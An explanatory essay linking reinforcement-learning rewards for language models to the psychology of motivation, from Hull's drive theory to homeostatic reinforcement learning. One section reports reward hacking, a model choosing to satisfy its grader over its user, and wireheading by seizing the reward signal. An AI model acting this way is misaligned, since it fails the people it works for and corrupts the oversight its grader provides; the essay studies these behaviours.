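# How trained AI relates to its reward signal: what the science of motivation implies

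## What a reward signal does to a system in training

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does. The system acts, a rule turns the result into a number, and a learning algorithm uses that number to change how the system will act next time. The system learns by trying actions rather than by studying worked examples of the right ones. This method produced programs that play Go better than any person, and the companies that build chatbots and AI agents now rely on it for the last stage of training.

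People disagree about what a reward signal becomes for the system it trains. It might work like a need the system tries to reduce, a pleasure it seeks, or a force that makes certain things attractive. It might also only change the system's behaviour, without becoming something the system pursues. Psychologists have argued over the same possibilities in animals since the 1940s. For AI, the answer bears on whether a capable system would try to take over its own scoring, whether it works for its users or for whatever grades it, and where its goals come from.

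### Reward, value and policy

The agent is whatever acts, and its environment is everything it interacts with. A *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number to what the agent does or to the state it reaches. A *reward signal* is the number the rule produces on a given occasion. Juechems and Summerfield's *Where does value come from?* gives the example of a driverless car whose researcher writes a function that adds points for arriving quickly and subtracts points for breaking traffic laws. The function exists as code before the car moves, and it produces a signal, such as −5, when the car runs a particular red light.

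Unlike a system in training, an animal has no outside source that scores what it does. The taste of an apple is a sensation like any other, and the animal's brain has to work out what the apple is worth. Juechems and Summerfield call this problem the reward paradox, and much of the psychology of motivation is an attempt to explain how brains solve it.

*Value* is the total reward that an agent can expect from a situation onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, uses making coffee to show how value differs from reward. Drinking the coffee is rewarding. Grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but it has high value because it leads to the coffee. That value depends on what the agent will do next, so grinding has no value for someone who then wanders off. Haas therefore defines value relative to a *policy*, the agent's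 way of choosing actions given what it has observed. In a neural network, the weights, which are the network's adjustable numbers, determine the policy.

### What supplies the reward for a language model

A language model starts as a network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, explains that the model at this point continues a text rather than answering it. Given a quiz question, it may well produce more quiz questions. Engineers then train it on examples of good answers, and after that they let it produce its own answers and score them.

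*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes three kinds of score in current use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Its prediction serves as the reward. For mathematics and code, a program can check the outcome by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running tests. Open-ended work has no such check, so engineers write a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria, and have another language model judge each criterion and combine the verdicts into one number. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all report using such criteria somewhere in their training or data pipelines, though they often document this only partially.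 A *grader* is any program, model or person that scores an AI system's outputs.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek chose rewards for two models. For the first, R1-Zero, it used only fixed rules, which gave one reward for a correct answer and another, of equal weight, for putting the reasoning between the required markers. The model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For the full R1 model, the company added learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers, and another DeepSeek language model judged each pair four times. A "human preference" reward can therefore be based on judgments that people did not make directly. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that systems in long training runs learned to exploit them.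 For the same reason, it used preference rewards in only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of training.

### One update, worked through

Whatever its source, the reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to change the policy. Most reward-based training of language models uses a form of *policy gradient*, a family of algorithms that make actions more likely in proportion to how far their reward exceeded a baseline.

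Take an agent with two actions, A and B, and a stored preference H for each. The agent's probability of choosing A is

P(A) = e^H(A) / (e^H(A) + e^H(B)).

Both preferences start at zero, so each action has a 50% chance. Suppose the agent chooses A and the reward is R. With learning rate α and baseline b, the update is

H(A) ← H(A) + α (R − b)(1 − P(A))

H(B) ← H(B) − α (R − b) P(B).

If the reward and the learning rate are both 1 and there is no baseline (b = 0), the preference for A goes up by 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the preference for B goes down by 0.5. The new probability of A is e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or about 73%. If the agent chooses A again and gets the same reward, the probability rises to about 82%. The steps get smaller as A becomes more likely because each update is multiplied by 1 − P(A).

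If the agent starts from the same point with a baseline of 1, chooses A and again receives a reward of 1, R − b is zero and nothing changes. With a baseline of 2, the same reward would lower the probability of choosing A to about 27%. The effect of a reward in this scheme therefore depends on how it compares with the baseline.

DeepSeek's algorithm gets its baseline from the model's own attempts. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right and a right answer gets a reward of 1, the average is 0.25, each right answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the rewards don't change the model. This is one reason the training succeeds only where the base model already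 gives the wanted behaviour enough probability, since the model can't be rewarded for an answer it never produces. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tie this result to the old problem of exploration.

Unlike in the toy case, a real network keeps no separate preference for each answer. The algorithm computes how each weight affects the probability of the sampled answer and shifts all the weights a little, so an update on one algebra problem also changes what the model does on others. The formula also contains no term for why the model gave the answer. If two networks reached the same rewarded answer by different internal routes, the update would strengthen whichever route each had used.

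### Where the reward goes

In the worked example, the agent chose before there was any reward. The update then used the reward as a multiplier to change the agent's preferences, and the agent's next choice came from those changed preferences. The agent never needed to observe the reward.

The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes ordinary training as a process in which the model acts through many episodes, the reward function scores them afterwards, and the algorithm then alters the model so that the well-scored actions become more likely. People often explain reinforcement learning with a dog that learns to sit because it likes biscuits, but the essay argues that the model is given nothing like a biscuit. It compares training instead to a breeder who asks a hundred dogs to sit and breeds only from those that do. This comparison is a little too strong, since training adjusts one network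 and does not pick among many, but it correctly shows the reward being used to change the model rather than being given to it.

When a language model is trained, only the learning algorithm has to receive the reward. The policy is a separate piece of software, whereas an animal's brain contains both. Textbook diagrams seem to contradict this because they draw an arrow carrying the reward from the environment to the agent, but the "agent" in those diagrams includes the learning algorithm as well as the policy.

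A policy need not receive its reward as an input, but in some designs it does. Many systems also contain a second component that learns to predict reward, and where it shares weights with the policy, information about reward gets into the policy too. A language model can also learn about its grader by reading. Its training text includes descriptions of how companies train language models, and a coding task may let the model see the test files.

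### Prediction error

A baseline can be what an agent has learned to expect in each situation, rather than a fixed number or a group average. The standard way to learn such expectations is *temporal-difference learning*, which corrects each prediction using the next one, without waiting for the final outcome. Haas gives an example from weather forecasting. On Monday a forecaster predicts a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday the forecast for Saturday drops to 60%. Monday's estimate was evidently too high, and the forecaster can lower it that same Tuesday.

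The size of the correction depends on the *prediction error*:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here V(s) is the value the agent assigned to the situation it was in, r is the reward it just received, V(s′) is the value of the situation it is in now, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 for later rewards. The error is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse.

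Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and food worth 1 follows a second later. Suppose also that γ is 1 and that the agent moves its estimate of the light's value halfway to the correct value on each trial. Because the light comes without warning, the estimated value of the time before it stays near zero.

| Trial | Value of the light beforehand | δ when the light comes on | δ when the food is due |
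|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Then, light but no food | 1 | +1 | −1 |

The prediction error shifts from the food to the light. Once the agent fully expects the food, eating it produces no error, even though the reward is just as large.

In the 1980s and early 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired at unexpected food, came to fire at a cue that predicted it, and went quiet when the expected food did not appear. In the mid-1990s, Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski recognised the pattern of the temporal-difference error in those recordings. The comparison has shaped research on reward ever since, though what else dopamine does is still disputed.

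### Habits and goals

An agent that has learned from reward may or may not know what its actions lead to. A *model-free* system stores only a value or a probability for each action in each situation. A *model-based* system stores what leads to what and how good each outcome is, and works out its choices from that. For example, an experimenter might take a rat that has learned a maze and put it directly into the best food box, where it finds the food almost gone. On its next run, a model-based rat would take a different route, while a model-free rat would keep taking the old one, perhaps many times, until it had learned from the poor results at the end of it.

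Psychologists make a corresponding distinction between *goal-directed* behaviour, which changes at once when its outcome loses value, and *habitual* behaviour, which carries on until the animal relearns it. They tell the two apart by outcome devaluation. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then took the lever away, let the rats eat pellets freely, and injected some of them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. After three such sessions the injected rats no longer touched the pellets. A day later the experimenters returned the lever, now disconnected from the pellet dispenser. The injected rats pressed less than the others from the start of the test. They had never been sick after pressing a lever, and the test gave them no pellets from which to learn anything new. The widely accepted interpretation, which some psychologists doubt, is that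 the rats combined two separate pieces of knowledge: the lever brings pellets, and pellets are now bad.

Adams followed this up in 1982 by varying the amount of training. Once the pellets had lost their value, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed much less, while rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as before. The same reward for the same action had produced goal-directed behaviour early in training and a habit later. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain runs both kinds of control side by side and follows whichever is more reliable at the time, which is planning early on and the stored response after long practice.

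Policy-gradient training is called model-free because the algorithm needs no model of the environment. That label describes the algorithm and may not fit the network it trains. A language model starts this training with a great deal of knowledge about causes and effects, and it can write out a plan before it acts, so a model-free update may strengthen the planning itself. Researchers have to test a trained model to find out whether it acts from habit or for the sake of an outcome, and which outcome.

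### Hacking, seeking and wireheading

Three kinds of misbehaviour go by similar names, and much of the argument about AI and reward turns on keeping them apart.

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, whatever the motive. The classic case is an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to circle endlessly, crashing into targets, instead of finishing the race. The agent did not need any concept of points or of a scorer to learn this. Circling earned more points than racing, so the training updates made circling more likely.

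*Reward seeking* concerns what guides the behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and is guided by its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one of their tests, the user asks for an odd number, while data attached to the request describes a grader that rewards even ones. A late version of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without safety training, reasoned explicitly about the conflict and chose to satisfy the grader instead of the user. The researchers selected that transcript by hand, so it does not show how often this happens. By their definition, the boat is not a reward seeker. A reward seeker can be hard to detect because it may behave impeccably for as long as the grader rewards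 what the designers want. The researchers also acknowledge that the boundary is blurred, since a model can be more or less aware of its situation.

*Wireheading* means taking control of the reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. A robot that pushed the person aside and held the button down would be wireheading. The model that picked an even number was not wireheading, because it tried to satisfy the grader without tampering with it. Højmark and colleagues mention, though, that a reward seeker might in the extreme try to seize the reward process.

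Turner also describes what it would mean for an agent to care about reward as such. Someone who eats a pizza normally gets the pizza and the reward together, so we can't tell from the eating which one they were after. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably takes the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. Turner expects that trained agents will mostly not be like this, but others disagree. Learning from a reward is different from aiming at it, and an agent can do either without the other. The update rule accounts for the learning, but it remains to be settled when, if ever, an agent that has learned from a reward also comes to want it.

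## Drive-reduction theory and the experiments that undid it

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists mostly thought of reward as relief from an unpleasant state. Hunger is unpleasant and eating ends it, so a hungry animal tends to repeat whatever it did just before it ate. Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, turned this idea into a quantitative theory in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). According to the encyclopedia article *Hull, Clark L*, Hull was the most influential figure in the experimental study of learning in the decades around the Second World War, and much of the research of that time tried to support or disprove his theory.

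### Need, drive and habit

In Hull's theory, an animal that is short of food or water is in a state of need, and need produces *drive*, an internal state that pushes the animal to act. Most drive theorists took drive to be unpleasant. What the animal then does depends on its habits, which are bonds between a stimulus and a response, such as a junction in a maze and a left turn. A bond gets stronger only when drive falls after the response. To *reinforce* a response is to strengthen it in this way, so the theory's central claim is that whatever reduces drive reinforces the response that came before it.

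A habit produces no behaviour by itself. Hull proposed that drive multiplies it:

E = H × D

H is habit strength, D is drive, and E is *reaction potential*, the strength of the animal's tendency to respond at that moment. The animal responds only if E is above a threshold. *The Motivation of Behavior* (Brown, 1961), a textbook sympathetic to Hull, illustrates this with invented numbers. If a rat's habit of pressing a bar has a strength of 5 and hunger puts drive at 10, E is 50 and the rat presses. When the rat has eaten its fill, drive might drop to 1 and E to 5, which may be below the threshold even though the habit strength is still 5.

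Multiplication also has consequences for choice. Suppose a rat has two bars, and pressing the left one has brought food twice as often.

| | Drive = 4 (hungry) | Drive = 2 (partly fed) |
|---|---|---|
| Left bar (habit 10) | 40 | 20 |
| Right bar (habit 5) | 20 | 10 |
| Difference | 20 | 10 |

Hull assumed that reaction potential also fluctuates at random, so the weaker tendency sometimes wins, but less often when the gap is wide. A hungrier rat should therefore pick the better-practised bar more reliably, and Ramond's 1954 two-bar experiment fitted this prediction. Less obviously, the theory also predicts that a hungrier rat should do worse when the better-practised response is the wrong one. Brown thought that only Hull's kind of theory predicted this.

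In this scheme, drive energises all of an animal's habits without selecting among them, so hunger can power a response that a rat learned when it was thirsty. Yet a rat can still learn to turn right when hungry and left when thirsty. Hull explained this by proposing that each need also produces its own internal sensation, a *drive stimulus*, which can become linked to particular responses like any other stimulus.

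### Why the theory was attractive

Saying that rewards strengthen behaviour is circular if a reward is defined as anything that strengthens behaviour. Hull's definition avoided this problem because an experimenter can know that a rat is short of food, and so predict what will reward it, before seeing what it learns. The theory also offered a solution to the reward paradox. If Hull was right, the state of an animal's body determines what counts as a reward, so the animal needs no outside scorer, and natural selection explains why bodies work this way.

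The theory also made detailed predictions. Food follows the last turn in a maze soonest, so rats should learn that turn first and work backwards to the start, and they do. The idea of drive also connected facts that had seemed separate. Withholding water from a rat, feeding it dry or salty food, or injecting certain drugs into its brain can each make it drink, work harder for water and tolerate stronger electric shocks to get it. A single quantity, thirst, accounts for all these effects. John Dollard and Neal Miller later extended the theory to fear, which they treated as a learned drive, and applied it to psychotherapy.

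Even some of the experiments that Hull's followers liked to cite had results that were awkward for his theory. Koch and Daniel found that rats which had learned to press a bar for food almost stopped pressing once they were full. The formula accounts for the effect of hunger, but the rats had also been deprived of sex. If all needs feed one common drive, sexual deprivation should have kept them pressing. Brown suggested that the rats were so full that a tendency to rest interfered with pressing.

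Teel's 1952 experiment raised a different difficulty. Teel trained rats that had gone 1, 7, 15 or 22 hours without food in a maze with food on one side, and made every rat run to both sides equally often. In Hull's theory only the rewarded runs build a habit, so hungrier rats should have favored the food side more strongly, but all four groups learned equally fast. Kenneth Spence, a colleague of Hull's, could explain the result with the multiplication rule, but only by assuming that practice strengthens a habit whether or not a reward follows, which Hull would not have accepted.

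The amount of reward caused enough trouble that Hull changed the formula. Rats quickly change how they respond when an experimenter changes the size of their reward, which is hard to explain if reward works only by slowly building habits. Hull therefore added an *incentive* term, K, which depends on how large the reward is and how long it takes to arrive:

E = H × D × K

In Hull's revised theory, a rat runs faster towards a larger reward because the reward offers more incentive, even if the rat knows the maze no better. Spence added drive and incentive instead of multiplying them, giving E = H × (D + K), and traced K to the small chewing and salivating movements an animal makes when it expects food. Under Spence's formula, an attractive reward can move an animal that has no drive, which Hull's formula rules out.

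Hull was also unsure what has to decrease for a response to gain strength. Gondra, who examined Hull's notebooks and unpublished manuscripts at Yale, finds that Hull wavered in *Principles of Behavior* between a reduction in the bodily need and a reduction in the drive stimulus, the sensation that comes with the need. The two reductions usually occur together, but experimenters soon found ways to separate them.

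### Sweetness without calories

Saccharin tastes sweet, provides no energy and passes through the body chemically unchanged. If reward is the reduction of need, saccharin should not reward a hungry rat. In 1950 Sheffield and Roby showed that a saccharin solution does work as a reward in learning experiments. They compared their method to sham feeding, in which an animal eats without being nourished.

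One possible reply is that rats learned to like sweetness because sweet foods had nourished them. But a learned preference should fade when the taste keeps coming without calories, and Sheffield and Roby's rats went on preferring saccharin across repeated tests. Jacobs also found in 1964 that very young rats prefer a saccharin solution to one of lactose, the sugar in their mothers' milk, even though they have had little chance to learn that saccharin's kind of sweetness means food.

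Valenstein and Weber, in *Potentiation of Insulin Coma by Saccharin*, objected to a different step in the argument, because a substance can lack calories and still affect the body. They injected rats with doses of insulin meant to kill about half of untreated animals, and gave them saccharin, water or glucose to drink. Glucose protected the rats. In nine tests comparing saccharin with water in 154 rats, significantly more of the saccharin drinkers died, and the first deaths among them came sooner.

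Saccharin is not inert, but that doesn't save Hull's theory. Insulin is dangerous because it lowers blood sugar, and one of Valenstein and Weber's guesses was that saccharin increases the amount of insulin available. If so, drinking saccharin makes a hungry rat need food more, and drive theory should predict that saccharin is punishing. Valenstein and Weber admitted that they could only speculate about whether their finding helps explain why saccharin is rewarding.

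Rats that drink saccharin eat as much food as usual. This would be odd if a sweet taste briefly reduced the drive stimulus, the sensation of hunger, as a defender of the theory could argue.

Calories do matter in the longer run. Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, found that taste alone made animals prefer a food and consume more of it. But taste without nutrition was a much weaker reinforcer, and animals worked harder over time for sucrose but not for taste alone. This gives the theory's defenders some support, but under the original theory only a fall in need can reinforce, so saccharin should not reinforce at all.

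### Calories without taste

Other experimenters tried the reverse and gave animals food that they could not taste. In 1952 Miller, by then a leading drive theorist, and Kessen trained hungry rats to go to a place where milk would flow through a tube straight into the stomach, or to one where they could drink it. The rats walked slowly to the first place and ran to the second, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018), a historical review by a neuroscientist who helped develop the theory that replaced drives. The milk in the stomach evidently rewarded them, but much less than the same milk in the mouth.

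Ten years later Epstein and Teitelbaum reported that rats would press a bar for liquid food delivered to the stomach through a tube in the nose. Garvin Holman could not repeat this, and *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning* (Sclafani, 2016) describes the experiments he ran to find out why. Epstein and Teitelbaum had refrigerated their food because it spoiled easily, so each delivery cooled the rat's throat. Holman's rats also pressed for cold food, but they were much less likely to press when the food was warm or when the tube bypassed the throat.

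A few rats still managed to feed themselves, but they licked and gnawed the bar while doing so, as if eating it. Holman switched to a retracting bar, which gave them little to lick, and rats tested with it did not work for the food. He then paired the food delivered to the stomach with a taste of saccharin too weak to support pressing by itself, and rats pressed for the combination.

Some experimenters had more success, but the effects were weak. Berridge cites a study in which rats that worked for food delivered directly to the stomach earned only about 30% of the calories they would normally eat. Trojniar and Cytawa (1976) taught rats to press for food by mouth, then sent the food through a tube to the stomach instead. The rats pressed vigorously in the first session and less and less over the next nine, like rats whose presses brought water or nothing. Rats that received morphine through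 the tube kept pressing.

Meeting a need does not reliably stop an animal from eating, either. In 1975 Turner, Solomon and colleagues gave dogs a full day's calories through a vein and let them eat ordinary food as well. The dogs ate their usual amounts and soon became obese. A defender of Hull's theory could reply, perhaps correctly, that the dogs were well nourished but still hungry, because hunger depends on the mouth and the stomach. But the theory's great advantage was that experimenters could predict from an animal's needs what would reward it, and it loses that advantage if drive can stay high after the need has gone.

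### What the gut can teach

Food in the gut does teach animals something, which gives the defenders a better argument. In another of Holman's experiments, hungry rats drank flavoured saccharin for five minutes and then received an eggnog mixture in the stomach. On alternate days they drank a different flavour and received water. When the rats could later choose between the two flavours, about 65% of what they drank was the one paired with eggnog, though the preference faded after 20 minutes. Because the rats had been hungry during training, need reduction could explain what they learned.

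In 1988, Sclafani's laboratory found a much stronger effect in rats that were not hungry. The rats had unlimited ordinary food, and whenever they drank a certain flavour, a carbohydrate solution went into their stomachs. They came to prefer that flavour 96% to 4%, and the preference lasted through as many as 40 days of testing without the carbohydrate. It is hard to see what need the infusions could have reduced in rats with unlimited food.

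Sclafani and colleagues later tested in mice whether a nutrient must supply energy to reinforce a preference. Hungry mice learned to prefer a flavour paired with a modified glucose that their bodies could not use for energy, but not one paired with fructose, which does supply energy. The likely explanation is a sensor in the intestine that binds glucose but not fructose. The gut can therefore reinforce a preference without input from the mouth, but it responds to certain nutrients, which may not reduce the body's need. Sclafani allows that restoring energy may add to the effect in hungry animals, but concludes that it is not essential.

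In other experiments, mice learned to lick a dry spout to have fat pumped into their stomachs. They adjusted their licking to the fat's concentration, which kept their calorie intake roughly constant. The researchers concluded that animals can regulate how much they eat without any sensation from the mouth. Sclafani notes that Holman would have objected that licking a spout produces sensation in the mouth. When Sclafani wrote in 2016, no one yet knew whether mice or rats would press a retracting bar for the same infusions.

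### Places of hunger and signs of food

In drive-reduction theory, drive pushes animals to eat, so anything that revives the drive should make them eat. Just as a bell that has often come before food makes a dog salivate, a place where a rat has often been hungry should make it hungry again, and the rat should eat more there. Berridge reports that rats typically don't eat more in such places, or drink more in places where they have often been thirsty.

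Signs of food and water have a much stronger effect. A cue that was present when a hungry rat ate can later make the rat start eating even when it is no longer hungry. A cue for water makes thirsty rats intensely active, as though they were searching for it. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because hunger builds up over hours while food arrives at a definite moment, which is easier to link to a cue. Still, the results are the opposite of what one would expect if the revived need moved the animal. They fit more easily with Spence's formula, in which incentive can produce behaviour when drive is low.

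The idea that drive is a general source of energy failed too. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, explains that hunger and thirst prompt the specific behaviours that relieve them rather than simply making an animal more active. Animals also eat and drink before they run short, which is hard to explain if these behaviours require a shortage. And hunger does not automatically make an animal work harder for food. The animal must first learn what the food is worth when it is hungry, a process called *incentive learning*.

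### Electrodes that motivate and reward

Berridge thinks the evidence that did most to turn psychologists away from drives came from electrodes in the brain. In 1954 Olds and Milner discovered that rats will work to send current into certain parts of their own brains. In the 1960s experimenters switched on such electrodes, mostly in a deep brain region called the lateral hypothalamus, without requiring the rats to do anything. The rats suddenly began to eat, drink, mate or look after young. Psychiatric patients with similar electrodes had sudden sexual urges or urges to drink, and would press a button to switch the current on.

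Drive theory predicts that a rat won't seek out a current that makes it eat, but the same electrode produced both behaviors. According to the theory, a current that makes a rat eat must be raising its hunger drive, so the rat should dislike the current and try to turn it off. If the rat seeks the current out, the current must be lowering a drive and should stop the rat from eating. Since the current increased the motivation to eat, its rewarding effect can't have come from reducing that motivation.

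But an electrode excites many kinds of cell at once, so a defender of drive-reduction theory could suppose that the current reached neighbouring cells for hunger and relief. Neuroscientists can now run a more precise test by activating one type of neuron at a time. Activating AgRP neurons, which are found in the hypothalamus, makes mice eat. Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015) found that mice later avoided a flavour that had accompanied this activation, as they should if hunger is unpleasant. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) found that mice would work to activate the same kind of neuron, which suggests that the urge to eat can occur without anything unpleasant.

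Defenders of drive-reduction theory have a stronger case with thirst. In a similar experiment, activating certain neurons made mice drink, and the mice worked to turn the activation off. Berridge suspects that the stimulation was unnaturally strong and that mice might seek a gentler kind, but in 2018 no experiment supported that prediction. No one in this dispute denies that severe hunger and thirst are unpleasant. The AgRP results only show that an animal can have a strong urge to eat without trying to escape the state that causes it.

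Drive reduction also persists in addiction research, where some researchers hold that people keep taking a drug to escape withdrawal. Berridge objects that addiction often continues after withdrawal ends.

### What need does

Need still strongly affects reward by changing how much a particular incentive is worth. Beck and Ellis, in *Sucrose reinforcement thresholds for hungry, thirsty, and non-deprived rats*, measured the weakest sugar solution that rats would press a bar for. Hungry rats worked for weaker solutions than rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty. Thirsty rats did not prefer sugar. If all needs fed one common drive, thirst should also have increased the rats' response to sugar.

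Other needs work in the same selective way. Warmth is more pleasant to someone who is cold, and very salty water becomes rewarding to an animal that is short of sodium. This also makes sense of Holman's rats, which would press for a faint sweet taste only when food reached the stomach with it. The state of the body had changed how rewarding the taste was. In Hull's last formula, the product of drive and incentive has held up best, provided that each need multiplies only the incentives relevant to it. The theory that replaced drive theory starts from this idea.

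In AI training, habit strength has a close counterpart in the action probabilities that a policy-gradient update raises after a good score. Drive has no counterpart in the ordinary training of a language model, because the standard algorithm includes no quantity that rises while the system goes without something, makes the system act more vigorously while it is high, and falls when the reward comes. The baseline makes a success count for more after a run of failures, just as food counts for more after a fast, but it only affects how much the algorithm changes the policy after a reward and does not push the model to seek one. Hull's incentive term would correspond to an expectation of reward that the policy can use while choosing what to do. Engineers who want an agent with needs have to add them, for example by giving it an internal quantity that runs down and making its reward depend on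 restoring it.

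## Reward computed from internal needs

Hull's theory ran into trouble because it held that nothing could reinforce behavior unless it reduced a need. In 2011 Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, revived the idea of drive in a form that a learning algorithm can use. They started from a gap in reinforcement learning theory, which explains how an agent learns to get more reward but usually treats the reward for each outcome as a fixed number. The theory therefore didn't explain why a food pellet is worth more to a hungry rat than to a full one.

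Their answer draws on *homeostasis*, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Each quantity has a *set point*, its ideal level. Drive is the body's distance from its set points, and reward is how much an outcome reduces that distance.

### Drive as a distance

If h₁, h₂ and so on are the current levels and h₁*, h₂* and so on are the set points, the drive in state H is

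d(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m),

where n and m are constants that shape the function. An outcome K, such as a meal, moves the body from H to H + K, and its reward is

r = d(H) − d(H + K).

With one variable, and with n = 2 and m = 1, drive is the squared distance from the set point. Suppose the set point is 10 and the animal eats one unit of food.

| Change in level | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
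|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7 | 16 | 9 | +7 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 10 to 11 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If drive is the squared distance from an ideal level of 10, and reward is the reduction in drive, the same food is very rewarding to a hungry animal and punishing to a full one. A meal can also be too big to give any reward, since going from 6 to 14 leaves the drive at 16. The animal should also avoid risk, because from a level of 6, two certain units give a reward of 12, while an even chance of four units or none gives 8 on average.

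Other values of n and m make needs compete. With n = 4 and m = 2, one unit of food is still worth 7 to an animal at 6 that isn't thirsty, but only about 4.3 if the animal is also four units short of water. Experiments favour competition, since thirst weakens responses for food and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. Hull's common drive implied that one need would instead strengthen responses for another.

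*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proved that an agent rewarded in this way has no reason to starve itself so that it can enjoy eating, provided that it discounts later rewards. An agent that goes straight from 6 to 10 earns 16. If it first goes down to 0, it loses 84 and then gains 100, which also comes to 16 without discounting. But if a reward one step later counts for only 90%, the detour earns 6. In general, the behaviour that earns the most discounted reward also minimises the discounted sum of drives.

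Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount the future at all. This claim seems too strong, because the argument depends on defining reward as a change in drive. An agent penalised at every step for its current drive would avoid the detour without discounting.

The theory also explains why animals act before a need arises, which Hull's theory could not easily explain. Alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature. When experimenters presented a distinctive cue before each daily injection, the drop shrank and had disappeared after eight days. On the ninth day they presented the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Warming up in response to the cue temporarily moves the body away from its set point but prevents a larger deviation later, so an agent that takes future rewards into account learns to warm up in advance.

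### Taste as a forecast

None of this yet explains why rats work for saccharin, which meets no need, or why they work so little for food delivered straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain doesn't wait to find out what food does to the body. It estimates the effect from taste and smell and calculates the reward from that estimate, written K̂:

r = d(H) − d(H + K̂).

The body still changes by the real amount, K. Saccharin tastes like sugar, so K̂ is large and the rat finds it rewarding even though K is zero. Food delivered through a tube has no taste, so K̂ is zero and the food fills the rat without reinforcing whatever the rat did to get it.

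An experiment McFarland published in 1969 separates the two effects. Thirsty animals learned to press a green key for water. McFarland then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for one group and to the stomach for the other. The first group took up the yellow key and pressed it until they had drunk enough, but the second group never took it up. When McFarland divided the water between the two routes, the animals stopped after the same total amount, whatever the proportions.

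Keramati and Gutkin's simulation reproduces these results, but they set K̂ equal to the true effect for water in the mouth and to zero for water in the stomach, which nearly guarantees that outcome. The timing of dopamine responses is better support. They occur as soon as an animal gets unexpected food, long before digestion could reduce any need. If dopamine carries a prediction error based on need, the brain must be using some kind of forecast.

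The forecast should also improve with experience, and some evidence fits this. In Sclafani's experiments, rats came to prefer a flavour that accompanied carbohydrate in the stomach, as they would if the brain had raised its estimate for that flavour. By the same reasoning, saccharin should lose its appeal when the calories never arrive, yet Sheffield and Roby's rats went on preferring it. Keramati and Gutkin allow the estimate to be partly learned and partly inherited, so a defender could say that evolution has fixed the value of sweetness. But unless defenders say in advance which estimates can change and how quickly, the theory can be adjusted after the fact to fit almost any result.

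Keramati and Gutkin's account of overeating is harder to defend. To explain why people and animals eat tasty food after they are full, they add a constant T to the reward for such food, whatever the state of the body. With T = 3 in the example above, going from 10 to 11 gives a reward of 2 instead of −1, so the animal eats past its set point. They justify the term with evidence that stimulating the brain's reward circuitry can make animals keep eating after they have met their energy needs. But because T is unrelated to need, they concede by adding it that drive reduction is only part of what makes food rewarding.

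### Salt and dopamine

Salt allows a more direct test, because rats normally avoid very salty water but seek it out when they are short of sodium. In *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, Van Swieten and Bogacz (2020) used a closely related theory to explain dopamine recordings by Cone and colleagues, who had taught rats that a cue came before an infusion of salt solution. Some rats were short of sodium during training, and some were short of it during testing, when the researchers measured dopamine.

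The usual prediction error, here r − V, takes no account of the animal's state. It therefore predicts a response to the cue in every trained group. Van Swieten and Bogacz multiply both terms by the animal's need, m, which is the gap between the desired level of sodium and the current one:

δ = mr − mV.

The corresponding signal at the cue is mV. The value of m was set at 2 for rats short of sodium and 0.2 for rats close to balance, and the size of the salt was set at 0.5.

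| State in training | State in test | Dopamine response in rats | Model at the cue | Model at the salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short of sodium | Short of sodium | To the cue | 1.0 | 0 |
| Short of sodium | In balance | None | 0.1 | 0 |
| In balance | Short of sodium | To the salt | Near 0 | Near 1 |
| In balance | In balance | None | Near 0 | Near 0 |

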